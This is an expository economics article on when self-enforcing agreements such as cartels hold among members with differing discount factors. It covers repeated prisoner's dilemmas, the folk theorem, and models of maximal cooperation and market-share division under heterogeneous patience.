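# Stability of cooperative agreements among agents with different discount rates

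## How an agreement holds without an enforcer

A cooperative agreement is self-enforcing when each member expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it, so it needs no outside enforcer. Cartels are the standard example. Competition law usually bans price-fixing, so a firm cannot ask a court to hold its partners to the agreed price. States that share a fishery are often in the same position, as are software agents that deal with one another under no common operator. Such agreements hold, when they do, because a member who cheats gains today but loses the others' cooperation later. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how heavily the member weighs later payoffs. Members seldom weigh them alike, and economists and game theorists disagree about how much harm that does.

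### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table below shows one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same table.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If the players meet only once, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

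In a repeated game, the same players face this situation period after period, and each can see what the other did before. To add up payoffs from different periods, each player weights a payoff one period later by a discount factor, δ, which is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 if it comes next period and as 8.1 if it comes the period after. Economists also express this preference as a discount rate, 1/δ − 1, which here is about 11%. A patient player has a high discount factor and a low discount rate.

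Now suppose both players adopt a trigger strategy, which means that they cooperate until someone defects and then punish. In the grim version the punishment never ends, so one defection brings mutual defection for good. A player who complies gets 3 in every period, worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 ever after, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

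3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, complying is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At δ = 0.4, complying is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67, so the agreement fails in its first period.

That inequality is the player's incentive constraint: the value of complying must be at least the value of the best defection. In general, let c be a member's payoff per period under the agreement, d its best one-period payoff from defecting, and p its payoff per period during the punishment. The member complies if

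δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. A larger temptation d raises it, and a harsher punishment (a lower p) brings it down.

The critical discount factor depends on the agreement, so the same game can have several. Suppose the two players take turns defecting while the other cooperates, so that each alternates between receiving 0 and 5. The player due to receive 0 could defect instead and get 1 in that period and every later one. Waiting for the 5 is at least as good if 5δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.25. Turn-taking gives the pair a total of 5 per period, compared with 6 under steady cooperation, but less patient players can sustain it.

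In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) applied the same arithmetic to cartels. Two firms with identical products and costs split a collusive profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole profit once, and the price war that follows leaves both with no profit, so the critical discount factor is again 1/2. With n firms it is 1 − 1/n (0.67 for three firms, 0.9 for ten), because each firm has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting. Slow reactions also raise the critical discount factor. If two firms can change their prices only every T periods, the critical discount factor per period is the T-th root of 1/2, so a pair that can respond only once a year needs a monthly discount factor of at least 0.944.

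Doubt about whether a rival cheated has a similar effect. In Ivaldi and colleagues' variant, demand sometimes vanishes by chance, and a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether this happened or a rival secretly cut its price. If the probability of such a shock is 20%, even an endless price war deters cheating only when δ is at least 0.625. Above 50%, no amount of patience deters cheating.

### Threats that members would carry out

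Ivaldi and colleagues name two conditions for effective retaliation. It must hurt the cheat enough to deter cheating, and carrying it out must be in the others' interest once the cheating has happened. Game theorists express this second condition, that threats be credible, as subgame perfection. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, this holds from every point in the game onward, including after a breach.

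In the example, grim trigger's threat of punishment is credible because once both players expect defection, a player who cooperates gets 0 instead of 1, so neither wants to stop punishing. A player's continuation payoff is what they expect to receive from a given date onward, valued at that date. At δ = 0.6, it is 7.5 while the agreement stands and 2.5 after it breaks. A player who defects gains 2 today but loses 0.6 × (7.5 − 2.5) = 3 in discounted future payoffs.

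The harshest possible threat is to hold a member to its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this payoff is 1. Grim trigger already imposes it, so no other threat would let players with δ below 0.5 cooperate in every period. In many other games, the minmax payoff is lower than what players get when they simply stop cooperating. Harsher threats are then possible, but carrying them out often reduces the punisher's own payoff. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European shipping case in which cartel members allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted company.

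Punishment that also hurts the punisher creates a regress, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) illustrate with a two-player game in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. A player gains 1 by cheating, and the punisher receives −2 in each period of punishment. The punisher will accept this only if refusing would bring a longer punishment, and whoever carries out that punishment must in turn be threatened with a still longer one. This chain of threats can continue forever if the players do not discount the future, but it breaks down with any discounting because punishments far in the future have almost no weight today.

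In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, after any breach each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the agreement. A breach during the punishment restarts it, so the players return to good payoffs soonest by completing it. With three or more players, those who carried out the punishment get a small bonus afterwards, which requires that one player's payoff can change separately from the others'. Fudenberg and Maskin show why this condition matters with a game in which three players choose between two options, and all receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, yet the average payoff is at least 1/4 in every subgame perfect equilibrium, however patient the players are. Because all three always receive the same payoff, punishers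 suffer as much as the target and cannot be rewarded separately.

Grim trigger also works only if a defector cannot find a new partner. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study anonymous agents who can leave a partner at any time and start again with a stranger who cannot check their history. A defector can then avoid punishment by moving from partner to partner. In their model, agents deter this by starting every new relationship with low payoffs. In one example, full cooperation yields 8 a round, and defecting against a full cooperator yields 17. Partners earn 1 in the first round and 2 in the second before they move up to 8. An agent who keeps defecting in the third round and starting over averages (1 + 2 + 17)/3, or about 6.7 a round, so staying is better if the agent gives enough weight to later rounds.

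Cooperation also breaks down when both players know the final date. In the last period, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Since they will defect then anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin found that cooperation can still last for most of a long enough game if each player attaches a small probability to the other being a stubborn type who cooperates until someone defects, whatever the date.

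### The folk theorem and how much patience it takes

Proofs of the folk theorem use these constructions. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a form that uses the simplest threat, a permanent return to the equilibrium of the one-shot game. Patient enough players can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for every player than that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin showed more generally that two players with a common discount factor close enough to 1 can sustain, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their minmax payoff. The same holds for larger groups if members' payoffs can vary independently.

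An agreement can hold even if players cannot observe each other's actions perfectly. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the folk theorem to players who see only noisy public outcomes, such as a market price. Their central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one can be statistically distinguished from a deviation by the other, so that the group can tell whom to punish.

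The theorem allows many equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating forever, taking turns and defecting forever are all equilibria for two players with δ = 0.9. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory identifies the possible equilibria of an industry but does not yet predict which of them will emerge. Members still have to find an agreement before the incentive constraint can sustain it.

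"Patient enough" can also cover a wide range of discount factors. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, point out that repetition is a far more plausible explanation of cooperation if the required discount factor is 0.7 than if it is 0.9999. These correspond to discount rates of about 43% and 0.01% per period, and few real agents would meet the stricter requirement. They also object to the assumption that all players share one discount factor, since economists let people differ in every other taste. Dropping this assumption complicates the proofs and also changes which payoffs the players can reach.

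### Why discount factors differ

The obvious reason firms differ in patience is the cost of capital. A firm that can borrow and lend freely at interest rate r values 1 euro next year at 1/(1 + r) today, so a firm that pays more for credit is less patient. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, also point to managers' incentives. Managers focus on the short term when their pay follows the current share price, when they fear losing their jobs if the share price is low, or when they still have to prove their ability and therefore choose projects with quick returns.

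Firms use different discount rates. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected about 7,000 figures for discount rates and perceived costs of capital from transcripts of companies' calls with analysts, covering 3,000 firms in 20 countries. The discount rates were on average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. The gap was wider at firms with little competition, with financial or organisational constraints, or with risks specific to the firm. Most firms revised their rates less than once in five years. When Gormsen and Huber sorted firms by perceived cost of capital, the median ranged from 7% in the lowest group to above 10% in the highest.

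These are required returns on investment projects, and a cartel manager may not apply them to the decision to cheat. Taken at face value, they suggest that capital costs alone seldom determine whether a firm cheats. Adding the average gap of 3 points gives discount rates of about 10% and 13%, or yearly discount factors of 0.909 and 0.885, both far above the 0.5 that a two-firm cartel needs. The difference between the rates matters only when the agreement is already near its limit. If four firms fix prices for three years at a time, the critical discount factor over three years is 0.75. A firm that discounts at 10% has a three-year factor of 0.751 and just complies, while a firm that discounts at 13% has a factor of 0.693 and cheats.

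The chance that there will be no next period can matter much more. A better product may wipe a firm out, a board may replace a manager, an operator may shut a program down. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if the firms survive each period with probability 1 − h, the effect is the same as multiplying their discount factor by 1 − h. Steady growth of the stakes at rate g works in the opposite direction and multiplies it by 1 + g, because there is more to lose tomorrow than to grab today. Putting the three parts together gives the effective discount factor:

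(1 + g)(1 − h)/(1 + r).

With an interest rate of 10%, a 20% chance of ending each period and no growth, the effective discount factor is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. This is equivalent to a discount rate of 37.5%, most of it due to the risk of ending, and it can sustain a cartel of three but not four. If the stakes instead grow by 30% a period, the effective discount factor rises to 1.04/1.1, or about 0.95, which could sustain a cartel of ten.

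That last figure assumes that growth continues and benefits all members alike. If growth exceeded interest and risk combined, the formula would give a value above 1 and the discounted sum would have no finite value. Growth also attracts newcomers, which is one reason European competition authorities have tended to treat it as an obstacle to collusion, although in the formula it makes collusion easier. The figure also assumes a fixed h, but h may depend on what the member does. For example, a manager who can save their job with one good quarter has a reason to cheat that a fixed h leaves out.

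The effective discount factor can also change over time. In *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, Dal Bó (2007) found that collusive prices and profits rise with the level of the discount factor and fall with its volatility. Two cartels whose members are equally patient on average may therefore sustain different prices and profits if their discount factors differ in volatility.

### Three differences that look alike

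Members differ in more than patience, and each difference affects a different term in the incentive constraint, so a member that breaks an agreement may not be impatient, even if it looks that way from outside.

A member's discount factor, on the left-hand side, measures how much it values the future. What the member values determines c, d and p on the right, so equally patient members can differ in whether they keep the agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues describe two firms with unequal costs. Suppose customers will pay 10, one firm produces at 2 and the other at 4, and they split the market. Per unit of total demand, the low-cost firm earns 4 under the agreement, 8 if it cheats, and still 2 in the price war that follows, since it can sell just below its rival's cost. Its critical discount factor is (8 − 4)/(8 − 2), or 0.67. The high-cost firm earns 3, 6 and 0 in the same three cases, so its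 critical discount factor is 0.5. If both have a discount factor of 0.6, only the low-cost firm cheats. The same happens when members have entirely different goals and one of them minds the punishment less.

How fast members grow or copy themselves is another separate matter. Two members with the same discount factor and payoff table today may diverge later because one doubles in size every year, or is a program that can run as many instances as its owner pays for. The g in the formula covers only growth common to all members. It doesn't cover growth at different speeds, because that changes the payoffs, and sometimes the number of players, as the game goes on.

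The remedies therefore differ. A cheaper loan might keep a cash-strapped firm in a cartel, but it would do little to keep a low-cost firm from leaving if that firm doesn't have much to fear from a price war.

There are five competing views on how differences in patience affect an agreement. The most pessimistic is that one impatient member can break it, because a member whose discount factor is below its critical value will defect and bring punishment on everyone. Against this, Obara and Zincenko's work supports the view that patient members can keep an impatient one in the agreement by giving up part of their share. A more optimistic view is that members can gain from these differences, since those who want their payoffs early can trade with those who are content to wait. A fourth view is that the danger comes from unequal growth, which can leave the faster-growing member with less and less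 need of the agreement and, where members copy themselves, can make defectors more numerous. The fifth is that binding commitment or a shared goal removes the problem, because members who cannot defect, or do not want to, comply at any discount factor.

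## The case that the weakest member breaks the agreement

If the terms of an agreement are fixed, each member complies only if its own discount factor is at least its critical value, however patient the others are. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating in every period requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. If one player has 0.99 and the other 0.45, their average is 0.72, but the second player still defects, because complying is worth 5.45 to it and defecting 5.82. The first player has no harsher threat to deter this, and if it foresees the defection, it will defect too. The two could still sustain a different agreement in which they take turns, which requires only 0.25.

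An agreement is more likely to fail in a larger group, because it holds only if every member complies. If each member independently has a 5% chance of not complying, the chance that everyone complies is about 60% in a group of ten and about 8% in a group of fifty.

David Hume described the threat behind such an agreement in a passage that Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) quote in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. Two neighbours agree to drain a shared meadow, and each knows that if he fails in his part, the result will be "the abandoning of the whole project". Hume thought a thousand people could never manage this, but Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in principle they could, provided nobody makes mistakes. In their example, a public signal reveals after each period only whether anyone defected. Each member's choice then decides whether the project continues, so the patience each one needs does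 not depend on the number of members. But this also means that a single member below its critical discount factor is enough to end the project for everyone.

### The weakest member need not be the least patient

Members who want different things have different critical discount factors, as the two firms with unequal costs did. The table below compares two members, A and B, under grim trigger.

| | A | B |
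|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Payoff from defecting, once | 10 | 7 |
| Payoff from cooperating, per period | 6 | 6 |
| Payoff during punishment, per period | 4 | 2 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Total value of complying | 15 | 12 |
| Total value of defecting | 16 | 9 |

A is more patient than B, but A defects and B stays. By cheating, A gains 4 at once and then gets 2 less in each later period, while B would gain only 1 and then get 4 less. Raising B's discount factor to 0.99 would not keep A in the agreement. A harsher punishment would keep A in, because A's critical discount factor would fall to 0.57 if A received 3 instead of 4 in each period after a breach. A's payoffs could be in money and B's in fish, since the units cancel in the critical discount factor. The weakest member is therefore the one with the smallest margin between its discount factor and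 its critical value, here −0.07 for A and 0.3 for B.

Models of cartels differ on which firm is most tempted to break the agreement, even when all firms are equally patient. Bos and Harrington (2010), in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, review two of them. In one, by Compte, Jenny and Rey, the largest firm has the strongest incentive to cheat if the others could not meet competitive demand without it. In the other, by Vasconcelos, the smallest firm has the most reason to break the agreement, and the largest has the most reason to abandon the punishment for breaking it. In Bos and Harrington's own model, members divide the cartel's sales in proportion to capacity, so every member has the same incentive constraint, whatever its size.

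The terms of an agreement can also determine which member is weakest. *Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms* (Hattori, 2021) compares two agreements between firms that differ in costs and patience. Under profit-sharing, the low-cost firm serves the whole market at its preferred price and pays the other firm to stay out. Under price-fixing, both firms charge an agreed price and split the customers, and neither pays the other. The table gives the critical discount factors in Hattori's example with unit costs of 1 and 3.

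| | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-sharing | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Price-fixing | 0.80 | 0.5 |

Under profit-sharing, the high-cost firm receives about 28 per period for staying out, and it could earn about 71 once by undercutting. Under price-fixing, the low-cost firm has more reason to cheat, because it has only half the market, the agreed price is higher than it would like, and it would still make a profit if the agreement collapsed. Two firms that both have a discount factor of 0.7 can therefore sustain profit-sharing but not price-fixing. If the low-cost firm has 0.85 and the high-cost firm 0.55, the reverse is true.

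Antitrust law has a related idea, the "maverick", a firm that constrains prices when an industry's coordination is incomplete. *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion* (Baker, 2002) proposes that merger analysis should centre on this firm, which limits what the others can achieve without necessarily ending their coordination. There is some evidence of such limits in the US beer industry. *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2021) estimates a model in which one brewer proposes price increases to a coalition of rivals, and finds that this raised profits above the competitive level by 17% in fiscal years 2006 and 2007, and by 22% in 2010 and 2011. In the model, the brewers' incentive constraints were binding, so the coalition kept its price lower than its members would have liked because a higher one would have given some brewer a reason to cheat.

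### How much cooperation a mixed pair can sustain

If an agreement can require less than full cooperation, a weak member may reduce cooperation without ending it. Haag and Lagunoff (2002), in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*, calculated how much cooperation remains. In their model, each member chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1 in every period, such as a share of full effort. They consider only stationary equilibria, in which each member keeps to the same level throughout, under the threat of grim trigger. Maximal average cooperation is the highest average level possible in any such subgame perfect equilibrium.

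Pardo (2011), a set of lecture slides on this model, uses payoffs that keep the arithmetic simple. Two full cooperators get 2 each. A player who defects against a full cooperator gets d = 4 and leaves the cooperator with a loss of 1, and mutual defection gives both 0. Haag and Lagunoff's results depend on two ratios:

- μ is the extra payoff from defecting against a full cooperator, divided by d. Here it is (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5, which is also the critical discount factor for full cooperation.
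- γ is the loss from cooperating against a defector, divided by d. Here it is 1/4 = 0.25.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the two members' levels of cooperation. Member 1's best defection is to stop cooperating altogether, which brings 4x₂ once and nothing afterwards. Member 1 complies if

δ₁x₂ ≥ x₁[μx₂ + γ(1 − x₂)].

The right-hand side is what member 1 gives up each period by cooperating. The left-hand side is what member 1 would lose in each later period if member 2 stopped cooperating, weighted by δ₁. Both are fractions of d. Member 2's constraint is the same with the subscripts swapped. Each member's level of cooperation appears in the other's constraint, so a member who cooperates less gives its partner less reason to cooperate.

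The table shows the solution when μ is larger than γ and member 1 is the less patient of the two.

| Discount factors | Highest levels of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Both at least μ | Both members cooperate fully |
| δ₁ < μ and δ₁δ₂ ≥ μγ + δ₁(μ − γ) | x₁ = δ₁/μ and x₂ = 1 |
| γ² ≤ δ₁δ₂ < μγ + δ₁(μ − γ) | x₁ = (δ₁δ₂ − γ²)/[(δ₂ + γ)(μ − γ)] and x₂ = (δ₁δ₂ − γ²)/[(δ₁ + γ)(μ − γ)] |
| δ₁δ₂ < γ² | No cooperation |

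When both discount factors are 0.5, both members cooperate fully. When they are 0.3 and 0.7, their product is 0.21, just above the 0.2 that the second row requires. Member 1 then cooperates at 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and member 2 at 1, an average of 0.8. Member 1's constraint holds exactly, since 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Member 2's holds by a margin of 0.02, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.40.

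Under this arrangement, the less patient member gets 2.8 per period and the patient member gets 0.8, compared with 2 each under full cooperation. The patient member accepts 0.8 because a breach would leave it with nothing after the first period.

In this model, making member 2 more patient increases cooperation only until its discount factor reaches 0.67. If member 2 had a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.7, it would not cooperate fully with a partner who cooperates at 0.6. The best the pair could do would be levels of 0.47 and 0.64, an average of 0.55. Above 0.67, further patience has no effect because member 1 is already cooperating as much as its own discount factor allows.

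A mean-preserving spread moves members' discount factors further apart while leaving their average unchanged. The next table shows such spreads for two members whose discount factors average 0.5. Pardo works out the case of 0.25 and 0.75, and the other rows follow from Haag and Lagunoff's solution.

| Discount factors | Less patient member's level | More patient member's level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
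| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the two members' discount factors move apart, at first only the less patient member cooperates less. Once the factors spread beyond 0.25 and 0.75, the more patient member also cooperates less, even though it has become more patient, because its partner offers too little in return. At 0.05 and 0.95, no stationary cooperation remains.

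Haag and Lagunoff prove that, in a group of any size, a mean-preserving spread of discount factors never raises maximal average cooperation, and lowers it whenever that level was strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof relies on diminishing returns to patience. A higher discount factor makes a member cooperate more, but each further increase adds less, and nobody can cooperate above 1. The patient members' gains therefore cannot make up for the impatient members' losses. A spread does no harm if everyone stays above μ. For example, moving a pair from 0.75 and 0.75 to 0.6 and 0.9 leaves both cooperating fully. The journal version, *On the size and structure of group cooperation* (Haag and Lagunoff, 2007), extends the result from the prisoner's dilemma to symmetric repeated games with a free-rider problem.

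### Why a larger mixed group can cooperate more

Haag and Lagunoff find that larger groups can cooperate more, even though every additional member is another possible weak link. In their model of larger groups, each member chooses one level of cooperation towards everyone, and its payoff is the sum of what it gets from each of the others. If all members have the same discount factor, group size makes no difference. To isolate the effect of size in a mixed group, they copy the whole group, so that the proportions of patient and impatient members stay the same.

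Doubling the pair with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.8 gives a group of four, with two members of each type. Each patient member used to face only an impatient partner and now also faces another patient member, so it meets more cooperation on average and has more reason to cooperate. Each impatient member used to face only a patient partner and now also faces another impatient member, so it meets less cooperation on average and has less reason to cooperate. In the solution to the constraints for the group of four, the patient members' level rises from 0.87 to 1, the impatient members' level falls from 0.37 to 0.35, and the average rises from 0.62 to 0.68. The impatient members react less because they give less weight to what the others will do later.

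Doubling does not always help. With discount factors of 0.3 and 0.7, the patient member already cooperates fully, so it cannot cooperate more in response to better partners. The impatient members' cooperation level drops from 0.60 to 0.55, and the average falls from 0.80 to 0.78.

Haag and Lagunoff give three conditions that together guarantee a gain from copying a group that cooperates partially:

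- γ is smaller than μ, so cooperating with a defector costs less than one would gain by defecting against a cooperator.
- The original group of n members is large enough that n/(n − 1)² is below γ. With γ = 0.25, this means at least six members.
- Among members who do not already cooperate fully, the average discount factor is above mμ + (1 − m)γ, where m is the group's maximal average cooperation.

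These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the pair with 0.2 and 0.8 can gain even though it is too small to meet the second. The result also assumes that everyone sees exactly what everyone else did, which Haag and Lagunoff acknowledge is harder to justify in a larger group.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's work on large groups shows how important that assumption is. If each member sometimes defects by mistake, someone in a large group will defect in almost every period, so a rule that ends cooperation after any defection would end it almost at once. A more lenient rule would punish everyone only when defections exceed some number, but then a single member's choice would rarely determine whether the group is punished. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that with such collective punishments, 1/(1 − δ) has to grow exponentially with the size of the group. They conclude that large groups need accurate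 monitoring and sanctions aimed at the individual who cheats. They give the example of the federation of Quebec maple syrup producers, which has more than 7,000 members and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules. However, the federation has government backing, so it is not a self-enforcing agreement.

Sanctions on individuals weaken the claim that one failure ends the agreement, because the others can punish the defector and go on cooperating among themselves. They may not need the defector at all. In Bos and Harrington's model, if firms are patient enough, there is always a stable cartel of the largest firms, while small firms stay outside, price just below the cartel and sell all they can produce. But in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) find that large populations cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some players may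 be of a type that never contributes, even if only contributors can receive monetary rewards. The weakest-member argument is therefore most convincing when the agreement needs every member, or when the only available punishment falls on everyone.

The argument also depends on terms that stay the same over time. Haag and Lagunoff point out that stationary equilibria prevent members from trading payoffs across periods, so impatient members can't receive more early on in exchange for patient members receiving more later. Their measure may therefore understate what a mixed group can achieve. They accept this because stationary play is simple for members to follow and makes groups with different discount factors easier to compare. Even without such trades, members may be able to change how they divide the gains. In Obara and Zincenko's price-setting model with adjustable shares, whether firms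 can collude depends only on their average discount factor.

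## The case that shifting shares can keep an impatient member in

An impatient firm will keep to an agreed price if its share of the sales is large enough, and a patient firm can give up some of its own share to the impatient one and still keep to the agreement. Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, modelled such a bargain between firms that sell the same product at the same cost and differ only in their discount factors. They agree on a price and a division of the market that stay the same in every period. As in the earlier cartel example, a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period and earns nothing afterwards.

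### The smallest share each firm will accept

Let the whole market be worth 1 per period at the agreed price. A firm with share s and discount factor δ gets s/(1 − δ) if it complies and 1 if it undercuts the others. It therefore complies if

s ≥ 1 − δ.

A firm with a discount factor of 0.8 needs 20% of the market, while one with 0.3 needs 70%. The agreement can hold if these minimum shares add up to no more than 1. For n firms they add up to n minus the sum of the discount factors, so the average discount factor must be at least (n − 1)/n.

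If two firms with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.8 split the market equally, the impatient firm values its half at 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, so it cheats to get 1. If it has 75% of the market instead, complying is worth 0.75/0.7, or 1.07, so it complies. The patient firm also complies, because its remaining 25% is worth 0.25/0.2, or 1.25. Their average discount factor is 0.55, just above the 0.5 that two firms need to sustain an agreement.

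This is the same threshold that identical firms face, so a difference in patience does not in itself make collusion harder. The agreed price does not appear in the condition because a lower price reduces the value of complying and the gain from cheating in the same proportion, so firms below the threshold cannot sustain their cartel by agreeing on a lower price.

A larger group can keep an impatient member only if the others are very patient. In a cartel of ten, a firm with a discount factor of 0.3 still needs 70% of the market. That leaves 30% for the other nine, which requires their discount factors to average about 0.967. If all ten were equally patient, a discount factor of 0.9 would be enough.

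Harrington considered only agreements with constant terms. Obara and Zincenko let prices and shares change over time and found the same threshold for the average discount factor. If the average is below that threshold, every equilibrium has competitive prices in every period.

It is easiest to see why changing shares cannot help when the price is constant. Each firm's continuation payoff must then be at least 1 in every period, since it could always get 1 by cheating. Call whatever it expects above 1 its surplus. The market pays out only 1 today, so the firms must expect the rest of what they are owed from tomorrow onwards. If every firm expected exactly 1 tomorrow, that would be worth only the sum of their discount factors today. Any shortfall has to come from tomorrow's surplus:

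discounted surplus tomorrow = surplus today + (n − 1 − sum of discount factors).

Below the threshold, the term in brackets is positive, so the surplus has to grow in every period. With discount factors of 0.3 and 0.6, the term is 0.1. Even if the firms start with no surplus, they need at least 0.17 in the next period, then 0.44, 0.91, 1.68 and 2.97. But the two firms' surpluses could never add up to more than 1.93, even if each firm had the whole market forever, so within five periods the agreement requires more than the market can provide.

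### How firms divide what is left

In the pair with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.8, the minimum shares are 0.7 and 0.2, which leaves a tenth of the market to bargain over. Harrington's firms use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the firms' gains from agreeing. Two firms split the market equally unless that would give one of them less than its minimum. The firm with the factor of 0.3 therefore gets its minimum of 0.7. If both discount factors are above 0.5, both firms get half, however much they differ in patience.

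Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, finds this symmetry surprising for firms that differ, and traces it to the assumption that terms stay constant. If a firm gets the same profit in every period, its discount factor only multiplies that profit by a fixed number, so it does not affect which division maximises the product.

In Andersson's model, two firms take turns making offers before the cartel begins, and each rejected offer delays it by one period. The less patient firm needs a larger share to stay in the agreement, but it is also more eager to settle and so accepts worse offers. The table shows Andersson's solution when the more patient firm has a discount factor of 0.9 and makes the first offer.

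| Less patient firm's discount factor | Its minimum share | The share it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

As the less patient firm's discount factor rises to about 0.76, its market share falls, because it needs less to stay in the agreement. Above that point, its share rises with its patience, because it is better able to hold out for a good offer. The main result of the published version, *On the role of patience in collusive Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson, 2008), is that the less patient firm's share does not move in only one direction as its discount factor rises.

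### Serving the impatient first

Constant shares are an inefficient way to favour an impatient firm, because they give it sales in later periods that it hardly values. In the pair with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.8, suppose the impatient firm has 70% of the market in every period. This is worth 1 to it, and the other 30% is worth 1.5 to the patient firm. If the impatient firm instead takes the whole market in the first period and 70% from then on, its payoff rises to 1.3 and the patient firm's falls to 1.2, and both still comply. A constant share would have to be 91% to give the impatient firm 1.3, and the patient firm would then cheat because its 9% would be worth only 0.45.

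Obara and Zincenko find that when firms collude efficiently at the monopoly price, the less patient firms sell first and the more patient ones come in later. An impatient firm's share can't fall to zero for good, because the firm would then undercut the others. In the long run, each firm except the most patient gets its minimum share of 1 − δ, where δ is its discount factor, and the most patient firm gets the rest.

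With three firms whose discount factors are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, this rule gives long-run shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The least patient firm gets a large share because it needs one to stay in the agreement. The most patient firm needs only 0.05, but it gets another 0.35 because it values distant profits most. The middle firm gets the smallest share because it needs less than the least patient firm and values distant profits less than the most patient one. This fits Obara and Zincenko's conclusion that the most patient and the most impatient firm tend to dominate the market.

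Whether a cartel would choose this path depends on whose profits count most in the agreement. In *Leader-Driven Collusion*, Ortner (2026) studies a patient leader and several less patient firms that have the same discount factor as one another. He looks for the equilibrium that maximises a weighted sum of the leader's profit and the others' profits. Serving the impatient firms first is optimal only if the leader's weight is below one half.

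If the leader's weight is high enough and there are at least three firms, the leader first takes the whole market at a low price that rises each period. In Ortner's numerical example, the leader has a discount factor of 0.92 and six other firms have 0.9. When only the leader's profit counts, the price starts at about 53% of the monopoly price and reaches the monopoly price after six periods. From then on, the leader has 40% of the market and each of the others has 10%. The others accept having no sales at first because undercutting the low price would earn them no more than waiting for their share.

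Ortner compares this path with several vitamin cartels, in which the largest firms gave up market share over time so that smaller ones would join and not defect. This is evidence that cartels shift shares to keep members in, but not that differences in patience are the reason. In Ortner's model, the leader gives up share in the same way when all firms are equally patient. With seven such firms, the first phase lasts five periods.

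Shares may also have to follow demand, because a firm has more to gain by cheating in a boom. In an extension of Ortner's model, the price buyers will pay varies at random. If the less patient firms have a discount factor of 0.9, each needs 10% of the market when demand is constant. When buyers will pay 5% more than average, each needs about 14%, and when they will pay 5% less, about 5% is enough. Fixed shares of 10% would tempt these firms to cheat in every boom.

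### Capacity limits and price leadership

The results so far apply when an undercutting firm can serve the whole market. Obara and Zincenko find that when firms have limited capacity, the average discount factor still determines whether they can collude, but the threshold now depends on the agreed price. The closer that price is to the monopoly price, the more patient the firms must be on average. Some groups can therefore sustain a moderate price but not the monopoly price.

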